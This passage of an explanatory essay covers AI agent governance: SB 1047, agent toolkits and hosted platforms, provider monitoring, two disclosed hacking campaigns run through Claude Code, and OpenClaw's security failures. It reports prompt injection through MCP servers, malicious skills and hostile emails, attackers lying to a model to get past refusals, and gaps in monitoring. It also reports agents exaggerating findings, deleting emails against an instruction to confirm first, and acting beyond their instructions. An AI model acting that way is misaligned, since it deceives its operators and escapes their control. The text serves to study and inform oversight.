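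The vetoed bill would have required developers of covered models to publish a safety plan, hire outside auditors every year and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm". Critical harm included mass casualties from a biological weapon, or $500 million of damage caused by a model acting with little supervision, if the same act by a human would be a serious crime. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the state attorney general could have held developers liable if models under their direct control caused harm.

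The bill also dealt with what other people did to a model. A "covered model derivative" could be an exact copy, a modified copy or a copy "combined with other software", so anyone who downloaded a covered model and put it in a scaffold would have created one. The original developer's duty of reasonable care extended to derivatives, and its safety plan had to describe how it tested for later modifications, including access to new tools. This would have made something like Davidson and colleagues' advice a legal requirement. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an early version went further and counted a dangerous capability even if it appeared only after someone had modified the model.

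The bill alarmed supporters of open-weight models, and the policy analyst Dean Ball argued that it would outlaw open models. *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* answered that most open models are derivatives of other models and would carry no requirements of their own. If someone built on Meta's largest Llama 3 model, Meta would be responsible for the safety of the result. This reassured people who modified models, but it was less reassuring for Meta, which would have had to consider how strangers might use weights it couldn't take back.

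One round of amendments to SB 1047 shifted responsibility from the original developer to whoever fine-tuned the model, once the fine-tuning used a quarter of the original training compute. The original developer had to give people enough information to tell whether they had crossed that threshold. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, by thezvi, summarizes this requirement as "tell us how many flops you trained on, so we can divide by four". The final text replaced the fraction with a fixed amount, 3 × 10²⁵ operations costing more than $10 million, and treated anyone who fine-tuned a covered model beyond that as a developer with duties of their own.

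Both versions measured only fine-tuning. A company that built a scaffold for a covered model would not become a developer under the bill, even if the scaffold made the model far more dangerous, because writing a scaffold takes no training compute. The campaign for the bill presented this as a benefit. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* said that businesses building applications would have "little or no new duties". The bill also did not hold the original developer responsible for harm from a combined system if its model had not materially contributed to the software's ability to cause that harm, and it required the developer to be able to shut down only the copies it controlled.

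The legislature passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a system handled sensitive data, made critical decisions or operated in a high-risk setting.

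Newsom's point about small models was reasonable, and the gains Davidson and colleagues found from tools and scaffolds strengthen it. His preference for looking at how people use a system also makes sense for agents, because the same model can draft a party invitation or run unsupervised with access to a bank account. But this approach works much better for hospitals and banks, which regulators already supervise, than for someone running an agent at home. Anderljung and colleagues had proposed making the developer responsible largely because rules for particular industries would miss such people. In 2025, California's SB 53 again put its main duties on developers.

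## 2024 to 2025: developers release agent toolkits and hosted platforms

While legislators debated how far model developers should be held responsible for other people's agents, the developers made those agents much easier to build. In 2023 a hobbyist had to write the code that called the model in a loop, gave it memory and connected it to other software, or use a library like LangChain. By the end of 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offered their own tools for this, and cloud companies would run the whole agent on their servers.

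Some of these products bring agent building back under the model developer's control and others do not, even though the developer supplies most of the agent in both cases. The difference depends mostly on whose computer runs the agent's loop.

### Built-in tools

The ReAct agents of 2022 requested actions in ordinary text, and the scaffold had to extract the action from it. If the model worded a request in an unexpected way, the action could fail. To prevent this, developers trained models to output tool requests in a fixed format that software can read reliably.

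Developers then started supplying tools as well. In March 2025 OpenAI's *New tools for building agents* (2025) introduced the Responses API, which lets a model use several tools while handling a single request. The API came with web search, file search and computer use. For file search, the builder uploads documents, and OpenAI stores and searches them. Computer use leaves much more to the builder, whose own code carries out the clicks and keystrokes the model outputs, on whatever machine the builder has chosen.

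Computer use was not very good yet. OpenAI's model completed 38.1% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of everyday computer work on which people score 72.4%. OpenAI recommended human oversight, added confirmation prompts and checks for prompt injection, and at first limited the tool to selected customers in its higher usage tiers. The Responses API as a whole spread quickly. According to OpenAI's *New tools and features in the Responses API*, hundreds of thousands of software developers had used it by the time OpenAI next expanded it.

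### The Model Context Protocol

Built-in tools cover common jobs, but most agents also need to reach a particular company's files, calendar or database. Each of these connections used to need its own code, so connecting five scaffolds to 20 services could take 100 connectors. If all the scaffolds and services follow one standard, each has to support it only once, for a total of 25 implementations.

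Anthropic released such a standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which its employees David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers had created, in November 2024. The protocol sets the format of messages between a scaffold and an "MCP server", a program that gives access to one service or source of data. The first version ran servers as background programs on the user's own Mac or Windows computer (Willison 2024, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*).

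With MCP, the agent that sorts an inbox would work like this:

1. The scaffold starts a mail server and requests a list of what it offers.
2. The server returns descriptions of its tools, such as "list messages" and "move message", and the scaffold adds these to the model's input.
3. The model requests a tool. The scaffold checks the permissions and passes the request on.
4. The server carries out the request in the mail account and returns the result, which the scaffold adds to the history.

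The builder no longer has to write code for handling mail, because someone else has written it, perhaps the mail company or a stranger. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* offered ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and other systems, and said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was good at writing new ones.

This convenience creates a safety risk, because the server's author now influences the agent too. The server's descriptions and results enter the model's input, which makes them another possible source of prompt injection. A careful builder therefore has to vet the servers as well as the model.

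MCP also gave Anthropic little control over agents, since anyone can use the standard with any model. For example, someone can use it to connect an OpenAI model to a stranger's server without Anthropic's involvement. Staufer and colleagues found that 20 of the 30 prominent agents in their index supported MCP by the end of 2025, although companies often promoted their own connectors instead.

### Agent SDKs

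An agent SDK is a library for building scaffolds, much like LangChain, except that a model developer publishes it. The builder installs the library, adds instructions and tools, and runs the result on a machine they choose.

OpenAI released its Agents SDK alongside the Responses API, as a successor to an experimental library called Swarm. The SDK supplies the loop, a way for one agent to hand a task to another, configurable checks on inputs and outputs, and a record of each run. In OpenAI's example, one agent reads a message from a shop's customer and passes it to either a shopping assistant or a refunds agent. The function that issues refunds is almost empty, with a comment marking where the builder should add the refund logic.

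Google followed in April 2025 with a framework it already used in some of its own business products, introduced in *Agent Development Kit* (Huizenga and Yang, 2025). Anthropic's library grew out of Claude Code and was renamed the Claude Agent SDK in 2025 as its uses widened. It includes tools for reading and editing files, running commands and searching the web. According to Anthropic's *Agent SDK overview*, all of this runs "in a process you operate".

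The Claude Agent SDK's permission system shows how much an SDK leaves to the builder. When the model requests a tool, the software first runs any checks the builder has written. It then looks for rules that forbid the action or require confirmation, applies a general permission mode, and looks for rules that allow the action. If none of these settles the matter, it calls a function the builder has written to make the decision. In the default mode, the SDK denies any call that needs approval unless the builder has provided a way to approve it.

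That sensible default protects careless builders who leave it alone, but a builder can choose another mode that approves nearly every call without asking. Anthropic tells builders to use this mode "with extreme caution" and warns that pre-approving only file reading does not limit the agent to reading. The agent can still edit files and run commands unless the builder has specifically forbidden them. Even a rule against changing a folder may not stop a script that the agent runs from writing there, so reliable protection needs a sandbox that the operating system enforces.

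OpenAI and Google published their SDKs as open source, so a builder can edit or delete any safeguard in them. Anthropic's commercial terms govern use of its SDK, but builders who dislike the SDK's restrictions can still call the Claude API directly and write their own agent loop.

Builders can also use a company's SDK without using its models. Huizenga and Yang advertise Google's kit as working with models from Anthropic, Meta and Mistral. OpenAI's works with any provider whose API follows the format of OpenAI's older Chat Completions service, and Willison (2025) notes in *OpenAI API* that others have widely copied that format. A builder could therefore take OpenAI's free code, connect it to an open-weight model on a home computer and have no further dealings with OpenAI.

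### Hosted platforms

On a hosted agent platform, the company that offers the platform runs the agent's loop. Amazon launched an early one, Bedrock Agents, in November 2023. The builder writes instructions and supplies "action groups", each of which lists the operations the agent may request and includes a function to carry them out. Amazon's software then processes the user's message, prompts the model and calls the builder's functions, according to AWS. AWS's *Track agent's step-by-step reasoning process using trace* explains that every response comes with a record of the agent's steps, including what it sent to each action group.

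If the shop moves its refunds agent to a platform like this, every refund request passes through the platform before it reaches the shop's code, so the platform can log it. If the agent starts refunding everyone, the company running the platform can stop the loop, which prevents further payments but doesn't recover money the shop has already paid out. OpenAI could not directly log the requests or stop the loop for a shop running its SDK. If the agent used an OpenAI model, OpenAI could cut off access to that model.

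Anthropic's hosted version, Claude Managed Agents, entered public beta in 2026. Its main appeal is commercial. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* argues that most organisations gain nothing distinctive from maintaining a scaffold, and that a scaffold needs tuning for the model it uses. But hosting also gives Anthropic much more information about what an agent does. According to Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*, the service keeps the full history of each session on its servers, so customers cannot use it with Anthropic's option to retain no data.

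This has two important limits. Customers can delete their sessions at any time, so the history may be gone when an investigator wants it. They can also have the agent's commands run in a sandbox on their own infrastructure while Anthropic runs the loop. Anthropic could then stop the agent from requesting anything more, but the files would be on the customer's machine.

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2025) describes a newer Amazon service that hosts agents built with any open-source framework and any model, including models outside Amazon's catalogue. A builder could combine OpenAI's SDK with a Google model and run the agent on Amazon's servers. Amazon would be best placed to monitor or stop the agent, Google would handle only the calls to its model, and OpenAI would have no role in running it.

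| Product | What the supplier provides | What the builder provides | Can the supplier stop the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in tools | Model and certain tools | Scaffold, other tools, credentials, permissions | Only by withholding the model or the tools |
| Model Context Protocol | Message format and some ready-made servers | Model, scaffold, choice of servers | No |
| Agent SDK | Code for the loop, permission checks and logging | Instructions, credentials, settings, a machine to run it on | Only by withholding its model, if the agent uses it |
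| Hosted agent platform | Running loop, session records, often a sandbox | Instructions, custom tools, credentials | Yes |

Some products don't fit into a single row. OpenAI's *Introducing AgentKit* (2025) announced a collection of products in October. The best known was Agent Builder, a visual canvas on OpenAI's platform where customers design an agent by dragging boxes together. Some of the boxes were safety checks, which customers could leave out. The finance company Ramp reported building a purchasing agent from a blank canvas in a few hours.

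In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Agent Builder on November 30. It recommended the Agents SDK to customers who wanted to keep their workflows as code, and agents inside ChatGPT to those who preferred to give instructions in plain language. The closure therefore gave builders more control over some agents and OpenAI more control over others. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode* announced that the original Bedrock Agents would close to new customers on July 30, 2026, and directed customers to AgentCore, which supports a much wider choice of frameworks and models.

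### What builders use

Hosted platforms give companies back some control, while SDKs mostly offer good defaults that builders can ignore. How much this matters depends on what people use. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence in *Measuring Agents in Production*, a study of working agents conducted between April and November 2025. They interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, then kept the 86 survey responses about systems in production or on trial with real users.

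Framework use differed sharply between the survey and the interviews. In the survey, 60.7% of teams used a third-party framework. LangChain and its companion LangGraph led with 25%, followed by CrewAI with 10.7% and OpenAI's Swarm with 3.6%, or about one team. Among the interviewed teams, 17 of 20 (85%) had written their own scaffold and called the model's API directly. Two of those 17 had started with a framework such as CrewAI and abandoned it before full deployment.

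The teams that wrote their own scaffold gave three main reasons:

- Frameworks were too rigid to fit a company's existing systems. One company deployed agents for customers with very different software and needed its own way to coordinate them.
- The loop is simple. Several teams preferred a small program they understood to a large library with many dependencies, and one had just written its own version of ReAct.
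- Some companies' security policies banned certain outside libraries.

The survey figure is imprecise because only 29 teams answered the question. Even if they were a random sample, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere from about 43% to 78%. They were not a random sample, because Pan and colleagues recruited them through agent conferences, an online course and social media. The interviews began with large technology companies that the researchers already knew, and it makes sense that established engineering teams would write more of their own code. Neither percentage is a reliable estimate of what most builders do, and Pan and colleagues advise against reading their results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

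Still, this is poor evidence that toolkits are restoring developers' control. The interviewed teams could all have used a developer's SDK, but most wrote their own loop. Their reasons suggest that better toolkits would persuade only some of them to switch. A ban on outside libraries would still apply to a better toolkit, and teams will always be tempted to write a loop themselves when it takes only an afternoon.

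The teams that wrote their own scaffolds still took precautions. Several built agents that could only read data, or that had to pass checks in a sandbox before changing anything. One agent investigated software failures and wrote reports for engineers without touching the live system. In the survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Security was a lower priority, however. The interviewed teams mostly relied on these restrictions for security, and 69% of the surveyed agents retrieved confidential data.

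Model developers kept far more influence through their models than through their SDKs. Of the 20 interviewed teams, 17 used closed models, and the other three used open ones to save money or to comply with rules about sharing data. Changing models can be difficult because teams fit their prompts and scaffolds to the behaviour of a particular one. One team kept old models running beside new ones because upgrades broke its agent. A developer that withdrew a model from such a team would disrupt its work, even though the team had never installed the developer's SDK.

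### Safety documents for finished agents

The finished products in the index by Staufer and colleagues are similarly dependent. The researchers chose 30 agents from 95 candidates. Each chosen agent had to be capable of fairly general work and either popular or made by a major company. Twelve were chat products, five controlled web browsers and 13 were platforms for automating business tasks. Seven researchers recorded 45 facts about each agent, using public information up to December 31, 2025, and gave the companies four weeks to correct mistakes. Only four companies sent substantive comments.

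Staufer and colleagues say that because the products rely on GPT, Claude and Gemini, an outage, price rise or safety problem in one of these models could affect many products at once. They also see an advantage in this reliance, since outside evaluators can concentrate on a handful of models.

The researchers also looked for safety documents about the agents, rather than the models inside them, and found very few. Of 240 entries on safety and evaluation (eight for each agent), 135 had no public information. Information was missing most often for business platforms, at 66% of entries, compared with 44% for chat products. The companies disclosed no results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and the researchers found no information about outside testing for 23.

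Some of these companies may have tested their agents privately, since the index could only record what they published. But nine of the 30 published capability scores, which makes general secrecy a less convincing explanation for the lack of published safety results.

Only four agents had their own system card, a document in which a developer describes a system's risks and safety test results. They were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. In each case the company that trained the model also built the agent, so no agent that an outside company had built on someone else's model had a system card.

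## 2025: what a provider can see when its API runs someone else's agent

Most agents built by third parties have no system card, and the model developer may not know that a given agent exists. But if the agent uses a closed model, its text passes through the servers of the company providing that model. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed two hacking campaigns it had found through such text, and they give some idea of how much a provider can learn from it and how soon.

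The shop's refunds agent could instead use a scaffold the shop wrote itself and a model from OpenAI. With each call, OpenAI receives the shop's instructions, the customer's complaint, the tool descriptions and the history so far. The model outputs a request to refund $40, and the next call usually contains the result. OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs can include prompts, responses and the results of automated checks on them. The company also has the account's billing and usage records.

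As with the inbox agent, OpenAI can't tell whether a person approved the action, whether the shop is real, or whether "refund issued" means that any money moved. It also can't tell who is using the account, since one API key might serve ten thousand shoppers or have been stolen. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* therefore leaves much of the supervision to builders. If an agent can take sensitive security actions, its builder should review each tool request, keep logs and block the action when no review is possible.

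### Identity checks

In April 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations to verify their identity before using some of its advanced models. According to Business Standard, they needed a government-issued ID, and each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* now allows each person to verify only one account or organisation. OpenAI may also ask for a selfie, company documents or a tax number.

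Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* listed several likely reasons for the checks, including blocking malicious developers and preventing model theft. The one most relevant to agents was identifying the people behind prompts that had got past other safeguards. Verification should also make bans harder to evade, because a banned person would need someone else's ID to verify a new account.

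But people who fail verification can keep using the models they already had access to, and checking the account holder's passport doesn't show who uses the API key afterwards.

### Automated checks

OpenAI also uses classifiers, programs that sort text by its apparent risk. If they repeatedly rate an organisation's requests to GPT-5 as high-risk, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the high-risk requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model. A week is reasonable for a builder who has to find one bad user among thousands, but it is a long time to let a malicious agent keep its access, even if some of its requests fail.

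OpenAI can suspend access to its models with the strongest hacking abilities while it reviews suspicious activity. The company is still calibrating these checks and expects to flag some legitimate security work by mistake, which is hard to avoid when attackers and defenders ask many of the same questions. Customers can appeal if they need access back before a seven-day restriction ends.

Checking requests one at a time also misses a lot. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software, then asks in another conversation about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either question alone could come from an employee protecting the company. Agents make the problem worse because they routinely break large jobs into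 small, ordinary-looking steps.

In 2026 OpenAI added a check for agents that may have misunderstood their instructions. *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reviews a model's reasoning and actions when an agent handles sensitive data or makes destructive changes. This could help both careful and careless builders, whose agents may do unintended damage.

How much the system helps depends on how the builder calls the model. With some uses of the Responses API, OpenAI can recognise later calls as part of the same conversation and block them. With others, it can only send an alert, and the builder must have set up a way to receive it. The system doesn't cover the older Chat Completions API, so two agents with the same model and the same bug could get different protection.

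The review also runs separately from the agent's work, so an action may be complete before OpenAI detects a problem.

### Safety identifiers

Most builders have users of their own, and suspending a builder's access because one user asked its chatbot about nerve gas would be excessive. OpenAI therefore lets builders attach a safety identifier to each request, a string of characters that stands for one user. OpenAI recommends creating it by hashing a username or email address, so that it doesn't reveal the person's identity. Builders can use a session ID for visitors who haven't logged in.

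Identifiers are optional, but if a builder doesn't supply them, OpenAI may suspend its entire organisation when suspicious hacking activity crosses OpenAI's thresholds. If the builder does supply them, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after warnings and human review. For other serious violations, OpenAI can block an identifier completely, and it currently has no way to unblock one.

The builder still has to stop a blocked user from opening a new account, which an honest builder who knows their customers can manage. Blocking individual users does little against a malicious builder, who chooses the identifiers and can invent any number of users. In that case OpenAI has to act against the organisation's account.

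### Investigations without stored data

To investigate an account, a provider needs a record of the account's activity. Customers on Zero Data Retention are harder to investigate because OpenAI normally leaves their content out of its logs. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) notes an exception for images that may show child sexual abuse.

OpenAI still monitors these customers for hacking and can suspend them. It also applies extra checks to each request, which may cut off a response partway. But its older safety systems for these customers judged each interaction separately, and Houze's example is a problem for systems that work that way.

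For severe risks, OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models, then store flagged content and have staff read it. It promises to notify the customer in writing first. Honest customers would expect this notice, but it would also alert a malicious customer to the investigation before OpenAI had collected the evidence. Requiring customers to get approval for zero retention reduces this risk.

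In August 2026 OpenAI previewed a less drastic option called Private Safety Processing. The customer stores the records, or OpenAI stores them encrypted with the customer's keys, and automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. OpenAI receives the type and severity of a suspected problem, but not the text behind it, and can use this information to decide whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate using its own records.

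Anthropic briefly required 30-day data retention. In a risk report that Axios quoted, the company predicted that customers would dislike the policy but called it "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests".

Its replacement, which Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced in September 2026, lets customers keep the logs in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's software scans the logs and sends warnings directly to the customer's staff. This makes sense for a bank whose API key has been stolen, because the bank wants to find the thief, but it relies heavily on the customer being honest.

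### Two campaigns on Claude

Anthropic has published more detail than most providers about what happens after it finds a serious case. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published in August, covered a criminal who stole data and threatened to publish it. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published in November, described a spying operation that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

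| | Extortion campaign | Espionage campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | At least 17 organisations, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions | About 30, including technology companies, banks and other financial firms, chemical manufacturers and government agencies |
| Known harm | Theft of medical, financial and other personal records; ransom demands from $75,000 to more than $500,000 | A handful of confirmed intrusions, with some theft of data |
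| Agent's share of the work | Anthropic gave no figure; a person directed the operation closely | 80–90% of tactical work |
| How Anthropic noticed | It did not explain | Sustained activity triggered detection |
| How long it ran | At least 17 organisations potentially affected within a month; no full dates | No start date; Anthropic detected it in mid-September and spent ten days investigating |
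| What Anthropic did | Banned the accounts, began building a new classifier and detection method, shared technical evidence with partners | Banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and authorities, improved its classifiers |

Both operators used Claude Code, though the spies had built a larger framework around it. These cases are a fairly easy test of API monitoring, because sessions in Claude Code are simpler for Anthropic to follow than sessions in someone else's scaffold.

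Refusal training failed to stop either campaign in time. In the espionage case, the operators lied to the model about who they were and why they wanted the work. The individual tasks looked legitimate on their own, so Anthropic could not have told from any one request whether the work was malicious. The activity as a whole was much more suspicious, with thousands of requests at its peak and several operations per second, faster than any person could type.

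Anthropic used the speed, volume and pattern of requests to estimate that the agent did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved important steps, such as moving from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. In one example, the agent worked for one to four hours and its human operator for two to ten minutes.

That estimate probably leaves out much of the human effort. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that building the framework was the hardest part and that people had to do it. He thought the operation would have needed a team of about ten without the agent. So the agent saved the group a lot of labour, but a novice with a Claude subscription could not have quickly done the same thing.

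The traffic could also make it look as if more attacks had succeeded than really had. Claude often exaggerated its findings, and it sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery. Anthropic had to investigate further to confirm the handful of real intrusions.

In a letter asking Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify, the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) noted that several intrusions had succeeded before Anthropic disrupted the activity. Without a start date, outsiders can't work out how long the group went unnoticed.

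Still, Anthropic could warn organisations that might not have known they were under attack, which is one of the most useful things a provider can do with this information. In its account of the earlier extortion case, Anthropic mentions sharing evidence with partners but doesn't mention notifying victims, although those who received a ransom note already knew about the attack.

### The missing evidence

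Many security researchers were unimpressed by the November disclosure. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* listed indicators of compromise first among the details that Anthropic had left out. Investigators usually publish these traces of a break-in, such as file names or network addresses, which other organisations can search for on their own systems. One security consultant quoted by The Stack called the disclosure "90% Flex 10% Value".

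Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote on LinkedIn that the attackers had used standard techniques that existing tools could already detect. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but asked which tasks the AI had really accelerated, how often people had stepped in, and how reliable the agent had been.

Klein replied, in the same CyberScoop article, that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. This is a decent answer for those organisations, but private sharing doesn't help a small manufacturer without an agreement or let independent researchers check Anthropic's account of what the agent did.

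The attribution to China is similarly difficult to check. Klein said that the infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and that the targets matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The usage logs added some circumstantial evidence, since the operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein also said there was other evidence he couldn't disclose.

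These clues are suggestive, but a provider's logs alone would be weak evidence that a particular government was responsible. The logs are much better evidence of which accounts took part.

### What remains after a ban

The person using an API account may not be its owner. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An identity check on that account would have identified the company they stole the key from. For its GPT-6 Cyber model, OpenAI requires customers to list in advance the network addresses they will use, which should make a stolen key less useful. When a customer buys access through a reseller, the developer may see only the reseller's account.

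According to Anthropic, the method behind the November campaign had spread by September 2026 to every kind of attacker it investigated, from state agencies to people working alone. Free attack frameworks now supply much of the scaffold that the spies had to build. None of the hacking cases in Anthropic's 2026 review involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic attributes this partly to those models' safeguards. That is encouraging, but the review covers only detected cases, so we can't tell from it how many attackers escaped detection.

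A ban also leaves the operator with whatever it has already stolen. In the espionage case, Anthropic found evidence that the group had given other teams its access to some victims' networks. Closing the group's Claude accounts could not remove those teams, so the victims had to find and evict them.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop she found it odd that Chinese state hackers used Claude when they could have used private models and avoided Anthropic's monitoring. She suspected they wanted to be seen. Or they may have thought Claude was the best model for the job. But a group that cared more about secrecy could run an open-weight model on its own machines, where no provider would receive the traffic.

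## Early 2026: OpenClaw and the spread of self-hosted agents

Most people who started running agents at home in early 2026 hosted only the scaffold, which ran on their own computer with access to their files and messages. The model ran in the data centre of a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI. OpenClaw, a free project by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger, made this setup popular.

Steinberger published OpenClaw in November 2025 as Warelay, a weekend project for WhatsApp. By January 2026 its name was Clawdbot. Anthropic complained that this was too close to Claude, so Steinberger changed it to Moltbot on January 27. Three days later he renamed it OpenClaw because, according to the launch post, Moltbot "never quite rolled off the tongue".

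The user texts the agent through an ordinary chat app, and the agent can answer emails, edit files and run commands on the computer where it is installed. Setting this up still took some skill, and one of the project's maintainers warned that it was "far too dangerous" for anyone who couldn't use a command line. Willison (2026) noted that AI.com, whose founder had paid $70 million for the web address, was advertising a version of OpenClaw for people with no technical skills, though at the time they could only reserve a name.

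### How OpenClaw works

The gateway is a program that runs continuously on the operator's machine. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, it holds the connections to WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and other chat services. Phones and other computers can also connect to it, which can give the agent access to a camera, a screen recorder or the operator's location.

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, describe a cycle that OpenClaw shares with several similar programs:

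1. An event reaches the gateway, such as a chat message or a timer going off. If it is a message, the gateway checks that the sender may talk to the agent.
2. The scaffold gathers the recent conversation, relevant memories and descriptions of the agent's tools and skills, and puts them in the model's input.
3. The model and the scaffold go through the usual loop of tool requests and results until the model finishes or reaches a limit.
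4. The gateway sends the answer to the chat app and waits for the next event.

Auto-GPT worked on one goal until it finished or its operator gave up, while OpenClaw keeps waiting for new events. Some of those events come from a timer. By default, OpenClaw ran the agent every 30 minutes to check for anything that needed attention, so it could act while its operator was asleep. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* describes a later version that turned these checks into ordinary scheduled jobs, each with its own history, making it easier to see what the agent did overnight.

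The agent's memory is mostly text files. During setup, which users call "hatching", the agent asks what its name should be, how it should write and how to address its operator, and saves the answers. One file, SOUL.md, describes the agent's personality. The standard version invites the agent to edit it, so an agent's instructions can change without its operator editing them. Pirch and colleagues stress that these files only influence the model's output. The scaffold doesn't enforce prohibitions written in SOUL.md.

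OpenClaw agents gain new abilities through skills, which are folders containing a file of written instructions and sometimes code. Operators can download skills from ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry, and an agent can install one by itself. The model reads the instructions and chooses which tools to use, rather than following fixed steps as a program would, so the same skill can lead to different actions on different days.

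The launch post promised users "Your infrastructure. Your keys. Your data." The promise about data is misleading for anyone using a hosted model, because every model call sends the provider some of the operator's messages, memories and files. Operators can instead connect a model that runs on their own hardware. But Steinberger advised them to use strong models because prompt injection remained unsolved, and in early 2026 the strongest models were closed. Model developers therefore kept some power over these agents, and Anthropic later used that power to restrict OpenClaw users. The project's maintainers had less power, because they could change the software and the registry but had no accounts to suspend and could not switch off a copy on someone's laptop.

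### What the stars measure

OpenClaw had over 100,000 GitHub stars by the end of January 2026. Willison counted 196,000 in mid-February, and by May it had passed 360,000, which Pirch and colleagues say made it the sixth most-starred project on the site.

A GitHub star is roughly a bookmark, which anyone with an account can add without installing anything, and many people presumably starred OpenClaw because it was in the news. Stars don't measure how many agents are running, what they can access or whether anyone supervises them.

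Other figures suggest the initial rush was over by the summer. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) counted changes to OpenClaw's code, which peaked at 16,832 in May and fell to 7,124 in June. Of the skills on ClawHub in late June, more dated from March than from any other month. These skills had about 62 million downloads in total, but one operator can download many skills, so this isn't a count of users either.

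### What went wrong

Because the gateway can run commands, a stranger who gets into it controls the agent. By default, it accepts connections only from the same computer. An operator who wants to reach it from elsewhere may open it to the internet, and a mistake in the login settings then lets other people in. When another server passed traffic along to the gateway, outside connections could appear to come from the operator's own machine, which the gateway trusts. OpenClaw now rejects such connections if the login is off.

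OpenClaw's maintainers share responsibility for exposed installations because they choose the defaults, which matter most to people who don't know a setting exists. As of October 2026, OpenClaw's *Security* page says that container images (ready-made packages that include everything the program needs) still accept outside connections by default. The page also tells operators to set up a login.

The maintainers also had to fix flaws in the code itself. Pirch and colleagues count over 100 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities since the release, five of them critical. That is a lot, though a famous project also attracts more people looking for flaws. When OpenClaw got its final name, Steinberger was still working out how to pay the maintainers.

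Malicious skills are a different problem because their authors intend harm. An author can hide an attack in the skill's code or write it into the instructions, which the agent will read and may follow. Cisco's security researchers tested one skill that sent the user's data elsewhere without the user noticing. In February 2026 the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious skills. The author of such a skill is plainly to blame, but may be impossible to find. ClawHub's operators can remove the skill, which protects later users but doesn't undo the harm already done.

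Prompt injection can happen when an agent reads a hostile email or web page, even if the operator installs nothing. Pirch and colleagues examined OpenClaw and three alternatives, including one designed for security and one from Nvidia that runs an existing agent inside a protected environment. All four put trusted instructions and untrusted text into the same model input. Several of the systems' protections failed against attackers with modest abilities, although the researchers thought established techniques from operating systems could fix many of the weaknesses.

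OpenClaw's security guidance from May 2026 says that the project usually closes reports of prompt injection without action unless the attack also gets past a login, a sandbox or some other boundary. This is a defensible way to sort bug reports, because no patch to OpenClaw will stop models from following injected instructions. But the guidance also says that the agent can, by default, run commands on the operator's computer without asking for approval, which it describes as an intentional choice for a personal assistant. With that default, there may be no further boundary once the model follows an injected instruction. Although the attacker is to blame, the maintainers and the operator decide how much damage the attack can do.

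Agents also did things nobody had asked for. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, posted that an OpenClaw agent had started deleting emails from her inbox even though she had told it to confirm before acting. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. Yue said her inbox was so large that the scaffold had compressed the conversation to fit the model's context window, and the instruction to ask first was lost. Auto-GPT's users had similar trouble with limited memory in 2023.

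Yue had relied on an instruction to the agent when she needed to restrict what it was permitted to do. If the mail tool had refused to delete anything without her approval, it wouldn't have mattered that the model forgot her instruction. As the operator, she is partly responsible, which she seems to have accepted. But the software should probably make this mistake harder to make, since even someone who works on alignment professionally made it.

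In another case the instructions were too broad. Jack Luo, a computer science student, set up an agent to explore what it could do and to join websites for agents. He later discovered that it had made him a profile on a dating site and was screening potential matches. It is hard to say whether the agent exceeded its instructions, because an instruction to "explore" rules out little.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

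Unlike the people in those cases, Scott Shambaugh had not chosen to run an agent. Shambaugh is one of the volunteers who maintain matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. It is downloaded about 130 million times a month, according to a post by Shambaugh that Longterm Wiki reproduces. The project required a human in the loop for contributions written with AI.

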